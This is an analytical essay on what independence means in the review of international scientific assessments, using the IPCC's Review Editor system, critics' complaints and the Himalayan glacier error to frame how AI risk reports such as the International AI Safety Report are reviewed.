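# Independence of review in international assessments of AI risk

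## How a scientific assessment is reviewed, and what independence can mean

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge and summarise existing research for policymakers, without doing new research. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up in 1988. Before publishing an assessment, its authors send drafts to outside reviewers, who sometimes return tens of thousands of comments. Someone then has to decide which comments change the text, and arguments about whether a review is independent are largely about who that person is and who can overrule them.

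Two international bodies now write assessments of the risks of AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. This panel of forty experts covers benefits as well as risks and published its first findings in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

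Both bodies deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that much of the data on these systems belongs to the companies that build them, and that researchers often publish important work on them outside peer review. An AI assessment therefore relies partly on developer evidence (test results, incident reports and usage data that the assessed companies produce or control) and partly on papers that have not been peer reviewed. The review of the draft may be the first outside check that some of this material gets.

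### What an assessment contains

The glossary in UNEP's *Environmental assessment* defines assessment as applying expert judgement to existing knowledge to answer policy questions, and separating what is widely accepted from what is unknown or disputed. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), an inquiry into the IPCC by an organisation of national science academies, has a similar definition, in which "independent experts" do the reviewing and synthesising. It does not specify whom the experts must be independent of. Farrell, Jäger and VanDeveer, in *Overview*, use "assessment" more broadly, for the whole social process by which expert knowledge reaches policymakers. In this broader sense, handling reviewers' comments is part of the assessment.

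Assessments also differ in what they cover. In *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), a committee of US experts distinguished three basic types. Process assessments describe what is changing and why. Impact assessments examine how the change affects people, economies and ecosystems, and response assessments examine what people could do about it. A fourth type, the integrated assessment, links the other three. The committee had environmental problems in mind, but the scheme fits AI reasonably well, since Bengio and colleagues examine what general-purpose systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks.

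Who should review an assessment depends on its type. The National Research Council thought that review by scientific experts might be enough for a process assessment. A report that weighs harms against benefits or sets out options involves value judgements, so the people affected by the resulting decisions also have a claim to comment.

### How this differs from review at a journal

At a scientific journal, an editor who did not write the paper sends it to reviewers and decides whether to publish it. Under *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), the reviewers only advise. The editor does not have to follow their advice, has final responsibility for what the journal publishes, and can reject a paper at any time before publication, even after accepting it. The independence of the process therefore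 depends heavily on the editor's position, and authors who dismiss a good criticism risk having their paper rejected.

An assessment often has nobody in that position, and it has a sponsor and a deadline. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council for its inquiry in March 2010, the council appointed the committee in May, and the report was due by 30 August so governments could discuss it in October. Outside reviewers read the draft that August. The council's board could in principle have withheld the report, but the governments' meeting would presumably have gone ahead without it, a problem journal editors rarely face when they turn down a paper.

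A journal reviewer can often ask whether an experiment supports the paper's conclusion, while a reviewer of an assessment is more likely to object that the draft relies too heavily on one study or leaves out a respectable minority view. The InterAcademy Council called the choice of which alternative views to mention a matter of professional judgement, and warned of confirmation bias, the tendency of authors to give their own views too much weight. Nobody can settle such an objection by redoing a calculation, so it matters more who rules on it than it would for an arithmetic error.

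The two kinds of review also have different aims. According to the National Research Council, journal review tests only scientific credibility. Review of an assessment should also secure salience, meaning that the report answers its users' questions, and legitimacy, meaning that those with a stake in the outcome get a fair hearing. These aims can conflict. Inviting governments to comment may make a report more legitimate to them but less credible to scientists who suspect interference.

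### The path of one comment

Suppose a reviewer thinks that a sentence in chapter 3 of a draft rests on a single weak study.

The authors write the draft under a chair, who is responsible for the whole report. The secretariat, the staff who organise the assessment and support its authors, sends the draft to reviewers. At the IPCC, expert reviewers comment on accuracy, completeness and balance, while government reviewers also consider whether the text is clear and keeps to its mandate. The National Research Council favoured review in stages, first by scientists and then by governments and other affected groups.

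Some assessments have no outside review. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises governments on substitutes for chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, did without it because the most important parties were already taking part and the text contained proprietary information. The organizers of an AI assessment that drew on company secrets would have a similar excuse for skipping outside review.

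Reviewers send their comments to the secretariat, which logs each one against the passage it concerns. The work is clerical, but drafts of the IPCC's fourth assessment drew more than 90,000 comments, and without a complete log nobody could later tell whether a comment had been rejected or lost.

Someone then accepts the comment in full or in part, or rejects it, with or without giving reasons. The record of that decision is the comment's disposition. The review is author-controlled if the people responsible for the draft make the decision, as they broadly do at the IPCC and both of the AI bodies. There is a good case for this, since the authors know the literature and have to stand behind the text. The weakness is that the people who chose to rely on the weak study also judge the complaint about it.

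An assessment may have an arbiter, a person or group other than the authors that judges whether they have dealt adequately with the comments. The IPCC calls its arbiters Review Editors. One arbiter may only confirm that every comment got a reply, another may send a poor reply back, and a third may hold sign-off, the approval without which the report cannot appear.

The InterAcademy Council put its own 2010 report through a check of this sort. Twelve experts reviewed the draft, and the council's co-chairs appointed two senior scientists as monitors to check that the committee had considered all the comments carefully. Both monitors sat on the council's board, so they were outside the author team but part of the institution publishing the report.

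Once the check is done, the text has to be approved. The InterAcademy Council's board approved its report. At the IPCC, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version for officials, line by line. A sentence that the authors corrected because of a reviewer's comment can change again then, for reasons the reviewer may never learn. By this stage, IPCC member governments have also agreed the outline, nominated authors and reviewed the second draft.

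Finally, the body either publishes the comments and replies or keeps them private. The InterAcademy Council named its reviewers but kept the draft and the review confidential to protect the deliberations. The reviewers did not see the final draft before its release. Journals have a similar practice, and the ICMJE tells editors not to publish reviewers' comments without permission from the reviewer and the author. The IPCC, by contrast, published the comments on its fourth assessment. Confidentiality probably makes reviewers more frank, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether each comment got a serious answer.

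### Four meanings of independence

People who call an assessment independent may have any of four things in mind, and they often don't say which.

Independence may mean that the reviewers had no hand in the text and no close tie to those who wrote it. The usual safeguards are a declaration of interests, which lists the financial, professional and personal ties that could bias someone, and recusal, which is withdrawal from a decision because of such a tie. The ICMJE asks journal reviewers for both. Complete separation may be impractical in a small field, and the InterAcademy Council accepted that the best reviewers of one IPCC chapter are sometimes people who wrote another. Reviewers who are separate from the authors can also have other interests that bias them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all among the industry reviewers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and each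 has a stake in how such a report describes its products.

A second meaning of independence concerns the arbiters of a review. Under the InterAcademy Council's test, someone who is not engaged in writing the report must choose the arbiters, and the arbiters must answer to that person or group. The IPCC did not meet this test in 2010, because the scientists with overall responsibility for preparing each report also selected its Review Editors. Arbiters chosen this way may still be scrupulous, but they have to challenge the people who appointed them.

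Independence can also mean that the whole assessment body is separate from governments. *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2007 study, calls for an explicit boundary between those who request an assessment and those who write it, especially during review, and for the experts to keep a veto over the scientific content. The Arctic Climate Impact Assessment came close to this, with scientists having the last word on its scientific conclusions and government representatives having editorial authority over the policy options. However, too much distance from governments can weaken an assessment. UNEP set up the Global Biodiversity Assessment to inform the Convention on Biological Diversity, but the treaty's own institutions never authorised it, and the National Research Council considered the lack of a mandate its most serious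 flaw.

Independence from governments can also work against independence of the arbiter. A rule that gives authors the last word protects them both from a minister who dislikes a finding and from a reviewer who has spotted a mistake. Bengio and colleagues state under the heading of independence that the writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". That is a strong claim of independence from governments and companies, but it also describes a review that the authors control. An outside arbiter not appointed by governments could in principle provide both kinds of independence, though someone would have to find and pay for one.

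Finally, independence can mean that the whole body is independent of its funders and of industry. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, contrast the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which draws on the regular UN budget, with the IPCC, which depends partly on voluntary donors who "may influence priorities or timelines". They present this influence as a possibility, not a finding. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, treat independence from industry and from states as separate matters, and add that it also matters whose evidence a panel admits. A body that takes no money from companies could still rely on them for most of its facts.

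An assessment can have one of the four kinds of independence without the others. In an invented assessment of battery fires on electric ferries, the reviewers have never worked with the authors, but the lead author rules on every comment, transport ministries approve the wording, and a battery manufacturer pays the staff. Only the reviewers are independent. If the authors' close colleagues reviewed it instead, and a national academy appointed an outside engineer to rule on the comments, only the engineer would be independent, and the ministries and the manufacturer would keep their influence.

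In another version, the colleagues review the report, the lead author rules on their comments and the manufacturer pays, but the ministries have no say, so the body is independent only of governments. In a further version, the ministries keep their approval and a charity with no ties to shipping replaces the manufacturer, so the body is independent only of industry and of its funder's interests. All four bodies could call themselves independent. But if the lead author misreads a fire test and a reviewer notices, only the body with the outside engineer has someone outside the author team whose job is to rule on the reviewer's objection.

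## The IPCC: authors decide and Review Editors oversee

The IPCC appoints Review Editors from outside each author team to monitor how the authors handle comments, but it doesn't let them rule on objections. Appendix A to the principles governing the IPCC's work sets out their duties and the rest of the review procedure (IPCC, 2013).

### Who chooses the authors, reviewers and Review Editors

The IPCC divides its assessments among three Working Groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III how to limit it. An elected committee called a Bureau runs each group under the group's Co-chairs.

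Governments, accredited observer organisations and the Bureaux suggest experts for each report. The Working Group's Bureau selects the lead authors and Review Editors from these lists, and can add people it knows through their publications. It should aim for a mix of scientific views, regions, genders and levels of IPCC experience among the authors, and must report to the Panel (the member governments meeting together) how far it succeeded. Lead authors can bring in contributing authors to supply text or data. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC (2026) reported appointing 664 authors from more than 100 countries.

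Reviewers mostly select themselves. The original procedure relied on governments to nominate them, but during the fourth assessment the Working Groups began inviting experts to sign up through their websites, and the IPCC (2011) agreed to continue this. Applicants state their own expertise. Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, knew of nobody whom the IPCC had rejected because of a weak publication record.

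Appendix A calls for independent reviewers but defines them as experts not involved in preparing the chapter under review, so other chapters' authors qualify.

The Review Editors for a chapter should normally include a member of the Bureau and an independent expert, and neither may be an author or reviewer of the material they oversee. A member of the Bureau, which selects the authors, therefore often helps oversee their work. The Bureau also selects the other Review Editors, so the IPCC still fails the InterAcademy Council's test for an independent arbiter.

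### From first draft to public record

A chapter usually starts as a rough draft that the authors show informally to selected experts. They then send a formal first draft to expert reviewers, normally for eight weeks. After revising it, they send a second draft to experts and governments for at least eight weeks, together with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers. The authors write the final draft in consultation with the Review Editors. Governments accept the chapters whole, without going through each sentence as they do for the summary.

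In both formal rounds, the Working Group's Technical Support Unit collects the comments in a table, and the authors write beside each one what they changed or why they changed nothing. The reviewer who objected to the weak study in chapter 3 would eventually get an answer, and could complain again if the sentence was still in the second draft. But there is no third round for experts, so outside experts get no formal chance to object to a sentence that first appears in the final draft.

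The authors usually know whose comment they are answering. In 2011 the Co-chairs of all three Working Groups opposed anonymous review, and the IPCC made no rule on it. Palutikof and colleagues want reviewers to remain named, partly because open registration exposes the review to organised campaigns. But naming reviewers makes it easier for an author to discount a comment from a known opponent.

The IPCC keeps the drafts confidential until the Panel has accepted the report. It then publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses on its website. Appendix A's list of documents that the IPCC must publish does not include the Review Editors' reports.

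After publication, anyone can report an error of fact. If the authors deny the error and an initial check doesn't settle it, the IPCC's chair can appoint at least three experts who had no part in the chapter to examine the claim. This is the closest the IPCC comes to an outside arbiter, but the protocol excludes differences of opinion with an author team, so a complaint that the authors relied too heavily on one study would probably not qualify.

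### What a Review Editor can and cannot do

Under Appendix A, Review Editors must ensure that every substantive comment gets "appropriate consideration" and that the text adequately reflects genuine controversies. They help find reviewers, advise the authors on contentious issues and attend the meetings where the authors go through the comments. They also submit a written report to the Working Group or the Panel.

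Review Editors have less power in practice than the word "ensure" implies. They don't draft the text, and the lead authors keep responsibility for it, subject to acceptance by governments. Appendix A doesn't empower a Review Editor to order a change or hold back a chapter. A Review Editor who thinks the authors have dismissed a good comment can argue with them and, if that fails, say so in the written report. Governments could in principle act on that report, though the IPCC acknowledges that the length and technical detail of the chapters limit how much anyone can change at that stage.

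If a disagreement remains after the review, the authors must record views that are scientifically valid but don't fit the consensus. The Review Editors must make sure that an annex describes any significant differences of opinion. The annex is potentially the strongest protection a dissenting reviewer has, because it would show readers that the experts did not all agree. But it is weaker than a dissent note, because the reviewer has no right to write it or to insist on its inclusion.

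### Where the role came from and whether it is changing

The IPCC introduced Review Editors in its third assessment, published in 2001, under procedures it had adopted in April 1999. A likely reason is the dispute over chapter 8 of the 1995 report, which examined whether scientists could detect a human influence on the climate. The authors revised the chapter after governments had accepted it at a meeting in Madrid, and critics accused them of removing expressions of doubt. The authors replied that they were responding to comments, as the procedures required.

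The 1999 procedures were plausibly a response to the 1995 complaint, since the dates fit and having someone outside the author team follow the revisions would have been a natural remedy. But the IPCC Secretariat's (2026) chronology of rule changes doesn't confirm this. It credits the procedures to an ad hoc group and gives no reason for them. Appendix A now addresses the complaint more directly. Once governments have accepted a chapter, its authors may make only minor editorial changes and changes needed for consistency with the summary, and they must list the consistency changes in writing.

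The next significant change followed the 2010 inquiry, which urged Review Editors to use their authority fully. The Panel raised their number from one or two per chapter to between two and four and welcomed a new guidance note on their role, but it gave them no power over the text.

As of March 2026, the seventh assessment was running under the same review rules. The IPCC is supposed to review its principles at least every five years, but the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the review that began in 2020. None of the amendments the Secretariat lists from the sixth assessment cycle concerns how authors handle comments. In February 2026 the IPCC's Bureau chose twelve topics for a new review, including Review Editors who come from the same institution or region as the authors they oversee. It also raised the idea of having Review Editors recruit reviewers and organise group reviews.

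Governments discussed the matter in Bangkok the following month and postponed it. According to the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026), they will consider the review at future sessions, "as appropriate". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks, reported that governments could not agree on a timeline for the seventh assessment and that friction spread to other topics, including the rules. The IPCC (2026) planned its next session for the second half of the year. Experts had already reviewed the first draft of a special report on cities, so any change would come after part of the cycle's expert review was over.

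### How many comments, and from whom

The fourth assessment received about 90,000 comments across all three Working Groups. The InterAcademy Council compiled Working Group II's figures for each draft of that assessment, and Palutikof and colleagues report the equivalent figures for the fifth.

| Working Group II comments | Fourth assessment | Fifth assessment |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 22,205 | 19,598 |
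| Second draft | 14,873 | 28,544 |
| Both drafts | 37,078 | 48,142 |

Governments sent 4,047 of the comments on the fourth assessment's second draft, and experts sent the rest. The total rose by about 30% between the two assessments. Some of that increase may not be real, because the fourth assessment's spreadsheets often had several staff comments in a single cell.

Few people oversee this process. Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors and 50 Review Editors for Working Group I's part of the fifth assessment, or about one Review Editor for every four lead authors.

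Palutikof and colleagues used the public record to study who reviews IPCC reports and what they comment on. At least four of the fourteen authors, including Palutikof, had edited one of the two Working Group II reports whose reviews they examined, so the study is partly a self-assessment. They compared the reviewers of the fourth and fifth assessments by country. For Working Group II, they also divided every chapter into twenty equal blocks of pages and counted the comments on each.

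In every group where reviewers could be distinguished from other contributors, at least 80% of the reviewers came from developed countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada together supplied around half of the reviewers for Working Groups I and II and about a third for Working Group III. Developing countries participated more in the fifth assessment than in the fourth, but most still supplied very few reviewers.

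Anyone can apply to be a reviewer, but this open invitation doesn't produce a representative group. Personal networks seem to strongly affect who reviews. Working Group III had 61 Dutch reviewers when one of its Co-chairs was from the Netherlands, and 21 in the next assessment. The number of German reviewers rose from 30 to 77 when a German became Co-chair.

Reviewers concentrate on the beginning of a chapter. On average, 35% of comments concerned the first quarter, 61% the first half, and only 18% the last quarter. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the executive summaries. A page may draw no comments because it is good, and some of the neglected pages were background or parts of long tables, but others contained specialised material that perhaps nobody qualified had checked. By contrast, a page and a half on geoengineering in one draft chapter drew 53 comments, several times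 the chapter's average per page.

Palutikof and colleagues examined four chapters of the fifth assessment more closely and found that Technical Support Unit staff had written about a quarter of the comments. Staff wrote almost half of the 391 comments on the first draft of the Central and South America chapter, and the researchers doubted that the review would have been adequate without them. Because these staff work for the group producing the report, the number of comments is a poor measure of how much outside scrutiny a chapter received.

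Two researchers also sorted the comments on these chapters by content, merging their original ten categories into five because they disagreed too often. About half of the comments concerned the science, and only 10 to 13% concerned minor matters such as typing errors. The study concludes that the review is "fit for purpose". That is a reasonable judgement of the comments, most of which could improve a chapter. But the researchers didn't assess how well the authors responded to them, deliberately leaving that to others.

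### The critics' case

In *Submission to the Inter-Academy Council Independent Review*, McKitrick (2010) argued that no safeguard in the IPCC process can stop a determined lead author. McKitrick is an economist at the University of Guelph in Canada who reviewed Working Group I's part of the fourth assessment. He was a party to the disputes he describes, because he had published papers questioning a temperature record used in the report.

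McKitrick's central complaint is that lead authors judge their own work and that of their critics. Phil Jones, a lead author of chapter 3, was responsible for the temperature record that McKitrick believed urban growth and changes in land use had distorted. Both review drafts left out the papers making this argument, and at least two reviewers objected. In a leaked email from 2004, Jones had told a colleague that he would "keep them out somehow".

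McKitrick's work did appear in the published chapter, but in a paragraph the authors added after the review had closed. They dismissed his findings as statistically insignificant, and he accuses them of fabricating the evidence for that claim. He is no more neutral on that question than Jones was, and his submission alone can't settle it. But his complaint about the procedure doesn't depend on who was right about the statistics. If his account of the timing is correct, no outside reviewer could comment on a paragraph in which the authors rejected criticism of a lead author's data.

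In another of his examples, reviewers warned that the chapter's method could overstate the statistical significance of temperature trends, and the authors added a cautionary paragraph to the second draft. According to McKitrick, no reviewer opposed the paragraph, but the authors removed it before publication. This is probably his best example, because anyone can compare the published drafts without guessing at motives. Appendix A would still allow such a deletion, since its limit on late changes applies only after governments have accepted the chapter. The Review Editors might object, but they couldn't prevent it.

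The IPCC's rules support McKitrick's account of the Review Editors, and he is right that nobody has a journal editor's power to reject the text. He quotes a 2008 email in which Susan Solomon, who co-chaired Working Group I, told a Review Editor that authors were responsible for their chapters and for responding to comments. He exaggerates when he concludes that the process resembles a weblog more than an academic journal, because IPCC authors, unlike most bloggers, must answer every comment in writing and submit the result to governments.

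His claim that the names of the lead authors are enough to predict a report's conclusions is less well supported. His evidence comes from a few topics he had worked on, and it shows that authors can misuse their control, not that they usually do. He accepts that many other parts of the report are probably sound.

McKitrick also argues that far fewer outsiders examine a chapter than the IPCC implies. He relies on figures from John McLean, published by the Science and Public Policy Institute, a group sceptical of mainstream climate science. McLean counted only 31 of one chapter's 62 reviewers as truly independent, partly because he excluded people whose papers the chapter discussed. That seems too strict, since a thorough chapter will cite most of the experts on its subject. The same figures show that more than half of the 62 sent only one or two comments. This fits the later finding that attention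 fades as a chapter goes on, and supports McKitrick's warning that some passages may get no proper review.

### What the Review Editors' reports contained

*IPCC Review Editors Comments Online*, an April 2008 post on the blog Climate Audit, described 64 of 69 Review Editors' reports on the fourth assessment as little more than form letters. David Holland, a British campaigner for disclosure, had obtained the reports. Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian critic of the IPCC's use of historical temperature reconstructions, runs the blog. The post's own breakdown adds up to 63 rather than 64, with 38 of 43 reports for Working Group II and 25 of 26 for Working Group I.

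The Working Group I form contained one sentence confirming that the authors had given all substantive comments appropriate consideration. Working Group II asked its Review Editors to confirm three statements, including one that the chapter properly reflected scientific controversies, and invited them to explain any doubts. Nearly all signed without adding anything of substance.

The Review Editors' reports can't show whether they were diligent or careless, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on them for oversight. Climate Audit's charge of rubber stamping goes further than the evidence supports. John Mitchell, a Review Editor for the chapter on past climates, explained that the main work took place in meetings, where Review Editors went through the comments one by one with the authors. Somebody could do that conscientiously for days and then sign a one-sentence form. But Mitchell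 kept no working papers and submitted only one report.

A few reports were more informative. John Zillman, a former director of Australia's weather bureau, was a Review Editor for the Working Group II chapter on key vulnerabilities to climate change. He wrote that its authors had sometimes implied they had accepted a comment when they had ignored it or deleted the passage concerned, and that they had rejected other proposals on misleading grounds. His report shows that a Review Editor could find and describe bad responses to comments. A writer at Climate Audit did not know whether the report had any effect.

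Mitchell wrote in his report that there would "inevitably remain some disagreement" over how the authors had treated temperature reconstructions for the last thousand years, but he judged their assessment reasonable and signed off on the chapter. No annex described the disagreement, although the rules required one for any significant difference of scientific opinion. McKitrick reports the same omission for other disputes he took part in. Mitchell may have thought that the disagreement wasn't significant, or that the chapter already covered it well enough. Even so, the critics have a good case that the IPCC did not follow its own rule.

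### The case for leaving the decision with the authors

The lead authors have usually read more of the relevant literature than anyone else in the process, and they publish the result under their own names. A reviewer who wants to change one sentence doesn't have to make the rest of the chapter agree with it. When reviewers send tens of thousands of comments, some will conflict, and someone who understands the whole chapter has to choose between them, which the authors can generally do best.

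Open registration strengthens this argument. If reviewers had binding powers and anyone with relevant expertise could sign up, an organised group could block or rewrite a chapter. Respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire were already worried that campaigners could overwhelm the review with comments. Author control limits the damage because authors can answer a bad objection without changing the text, however many people submit it.

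McKitrick's proposed alternative would require many other changes. Three to five named referees would review each section and negotiate with the lead authors until both sides agreed, with a note recording any serious dissent. He accepts that the IPCC would have to choose referees more formally than it does now. If the two sides could not agree, a 21-member board created independently of the IPCC could impose final wording. At most seven of its members could come from climate science, meteorology or the earth sciences.

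Unlike Review Editors, such a board would be an independent arbiter. But at least two-thirds of its members would come from other fields, and they could overrule specialists on a specialist question. This might work well for disputes about statistics, McKitrick's main interest, and rather badly for those about clouds or ice sheets. Members could ask for expert advice, but they would then need a way to choose experts whom both sides trusted.

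Defenders of the present system also point to the written responses and the public record. Mitchell told Holland, in a reply quoted by Climate Audit, that anyone who wanted to know how the authors had dealt with comments should look there. This is a substantial safeguard, and many journals offer nothing like it. McKitrick and Palutikof's team reached very different conclusions about the IPCC, but both could check their claims against the record.

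Review also clearly worked in some cases. One reviewer noticed that a draft rated scientific understanding of the sun's past influence on climate as "medium", up from "very low" in the previous assessment, and that the new rating contradicted another passage in the same draft. The authors changed the rating to "low". McKitrick presents the exchange as haggling, but it corrected an inconsistency in the draft.

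Zillman found that a written response to a comment can still be a poor one. The InterAcademy Council reported that authors working to a tight schedule did not always revise the text adequately, and that Review Editors did not always demand an explanation when authors rejected a comment. Nearly everyone it consulted thought that Review Editors needed more authority. This group included people with direct experience of the IPCC as well as its opponents, so hostility to climate science doesn't explain the complaint. The inquiry didn't measure how often authors mishandle comments.

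Another limitation of the public record is that it appears only after the Panel has accepted the report. Outsiders can then discover that a reviewer questioned a claim and got an inadequate answer, but by then governments and journalists may already be repeating the claim.

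## The Himalayan glacier error and the 2010 inquiry

In April 2007, the IPCC's Working Group II published a chapter on Asia that put a "very high" likelihood on the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The estimate was badly wrong. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist at the University of Innsbruck who contributed to the same assessment, told AFP (2010) that ice loss would have to increase twentyfold for the glaciers to disappear that soon. The chapter also contradicted itself by projecting in the next sentence that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035.

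The error became a scandal in early 2010 and helped prompt the InterAcademy Council's inquiry. Because the IPCC had published the comments on its drafts, the council could check who had questioned the passage and what the authors had replied.

The IPCC took the claim from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. The Hindu linked it to a 1999 article in the magazine New Scientist, which quoted the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain as saying the glaciers would vanish within 40 years. Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, argued that the two sentences repeated errors from improperly cited sources and should not have reached even the first draft.

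IPCC authors may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, and Working Group II relies heavily on it. In the third assessment, journal articles made up 84% of Working Group I's references but only 59% of Working Group II's. The rules required authors to check the quality of other sources and label them in the reference list. The inquiry found few such labels in the fourth assessment. The failure therefore began with authors who trusted a source they should have checked, before any outside reviewer saw the chapter.

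### What reviewers said about the passage

The Asia chapter received 882 expert comments on its first draft and 526 on its second, plus 145 from governments. According to the inquiry, six experts reviewed the glacier section in the first draft and none criticised it. Experts made twelve comments on the section in the second draft, two of which concerned the false claim. The inquiry listed these two with two complaints about references and an objection from the Indian government to the draft Summary for Policymakers.

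| Reviewer | Objection | Writing team's reply |
|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University (E10-466) | The draft gives the glaciers 100,000 square kilometres just after saying that they will disappear | "Missed to clarify this one" |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University (E10-468) | The claim may not hold for very large glaciers in the western Himalaya, which may be expanding | Could not get hold of the papers she suggested, but would consider them in the final version |
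| Clair Hanson, IPCC Technical Support Unit (E10-471 and E10-472) | Only three references in six pages, and one in the whole section | "More references added" |
| Government of India, on the summary (GSPM-643) | A "very drastic conclusion" that needs a reference or should go | Removed the boxes and cut the text to about 8–10 lines per region |

Saltz had found a plain contradiction, and the authors admitted they had not dealt with it. They left both sentences in the chapter. If they had tried to reconcile them, they would probably have had to return to their source, and might have noticed how weak it was.

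Fowler's comment took more work to address. One of the papers she cited reported widespread glacier expansion in the late 1990s in the central Karakoram, at the western end of the region. Another, which she had co-written and a journal had accepted, linked the glaciers' thickening to falling summer temperatures. The inquiry thought either paper would have made the authors more cautious. But neither Fowler nor Saltz said the 2035 date was impossible. The authors could have accepted Fowler's comment in full by adding an exception for the Karakoram and keeping the date for everywhere else.

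Hanson came closest to the underlying problem, since a section with one reference depends entirely on that reference being good. Adding more references answered her comment but did not test the original one. Similarly, after the Indian government objected, the team writing the summary shortened its text, but the claim stayed in the chapter. Apparently nobody asked whether a conclusion too drastic for the summary was also too drastic for the chapter.

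The section took up less than two pages of the 70-page second draft, the IPCC's *Chapter 10* (2006), and received twelve expert comments, roughly the chapter's average for its length. But none of its reviewers knew enough about glaciers to reject the date outright. Kaser explained that glaciologists had concentrated on Working Group I's volume instead.

He also told AFP that he had warned colleagues about the date in late 2006. The deadline for comments on the second draft was 21 July that year, so his warning came too late to be recorded as a formal comment that required an answer. The authors may still have had time to act on it, since publication was months away.

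### A disputed comment on the first draft

The Swiss government challenged part of the inquiry's account in its submission to the IPCC's *Compilation of comments received from Governments* (2010), citing two entries in the first-draft record, 10-820 and 10-821. Switzerland said that a reviewer had asked the authors to delete the critical section and that they had treated this as an irrelevant editorial comment. If that is right, the inquiry was wrong to report that no first-draft comment was critical, and the authors had an earlier and much clearer warning than anything from Saltz or Fowler.

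Other replies to comments on the first draft were also uninformative. One reviewer complained that the chapter contained a lot of climate science, much of which should be removed because it did not belong in a regional chapter (IPCC, 2005). The authors replied that they had considered the comments "appropriately" in the second draft. The reviewer might well have wanted to cut a forecast of glacier retreat, but the reply does not show what the authors did.

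### What the Review Editors failed to do

The inquiry blamed the authors and also the Review Editors, who had not ensured that the authors dealt adequately with the comments or that the chapter reflected the disagreement over the Karakoram.

Review Editors could not rewrite the chapter, but they had some leverage. In its instructions for the summary's comment record, the IPCC (2006) told the writing team to return its replies by 8 December 2006, once they were complete "to the satisfaction of the Review Editors". If the same instruction applied to the Asia chapter, a Review Editor could have refused to accept a reply that openly admitted failure. In its sign-off form, the IPCC's *Statement by Review Editor* (2008), Working Group II also asked Review Editors to confirm, from their own reading of the final draft, that the review was satisfactorily complete. Anyone who read the glacier passage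 at that stage could have spotted the contradiction that Saltz did.

### How much one error proves

The glacier case shows that the IPCC's review could not be relied on to catch a serious mistake. It also shows that authors could record that they had failed to deal with a comment, leave the text alone, and still get the chapter accepted.

But the case can't show how often this happened. The inquiry examined these comments because the passage was already known to be wrong, and they were a tiny fraction of the total. Estimating a failure rate would require taking a random sample of comments, judging which reviewers were right and checking how the authors responded. The inquiry did not attempt this in the short time it had. A fair estimate would also have to count the mistakes reviewers caught, which get no news coverage.

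The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency reviewed Working Group II's regional chapters and summary more systematically. It found errors and thought the summary concentrated more on the harmful effects of climate change than the chapters did, but it concluded that the assessment's key findings were unaffected. This is good evidence that the glacier error did not discredit the whole report. It is much weaker evidence that the review process worked well, because a report can reach sound conclusions even when review comments are handled poorly.

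The case also gives limited support to McKitrick's argument that lead authors use their control to protect their own work. Nothing in the authors' replies suggests that they had a stake in the 2035 date. They seem to have been short of time, and Fowler also seems to have lacked access to journals. Malaysia and Switzerland both told the IPCC that authors in developing countries might need help obtaining literature. The Technical Support Unit could have emailed the papers to the authors, which would have been much easier than redesigning the review.

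It is also not certain that an independent arbiter would have prevented the error. An arbiter who only ruled on comments would have seen a query about a number and a doubt about some of the glaciers. A careful one would surely have sent Saltz's comment back, and that might have been enough. But the authors could have satisfied a less careful arbiter by deleting the figure of 100,000 square kilometres, which would have removed the contradiction but left the false date in place.

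### The inquiry's remedies

The InterAcademy Council thought that the IPCC's existing rules were broadly sound and that the IPCC should enforce them better. On review, it mainly recommended that the IPCC encourage Review Editors to use their full authority. It wanted them to pay special attention to comments that pointed out contradictions, missing literature or possible errors. Saltz's and Fowler's comments both fit that description. The Council also suggested better guidance and staff support.

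A second recommendation was meant to stop important comments from getting lost among trivial ones. Soon after each review closed, the Review Editors would write a summary of the most significant issues that reviewers had raised. The authors would then have three levels of duty:

- a detailed written response to each issue in the summary
- a short response to every other comment on substance
- no written response to editorial comments, such as corrections of spelling or style.

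The inquiry took the idea from the US National Research Council, which required its authors to respond only to the significant issues and any other substantive comments they had rejected. The inquiry asked IPCC authors to do more, so that outsiders could still trace every substantive change.

This would have been a real improvement for chapters with a thousand or more comments. It might have caught the glacier error, depending on how the Review Editors read a one-line query about a number. Saltz's comment looks minor unless the reader asks which of the two sentences is true. The Swiss example is more troubling, because an author who wrongly classed a request for deletion as editorial would no longer have to answer it. Switzerland similarly warned that the line between editorial and substantive comments is often hard to draw.

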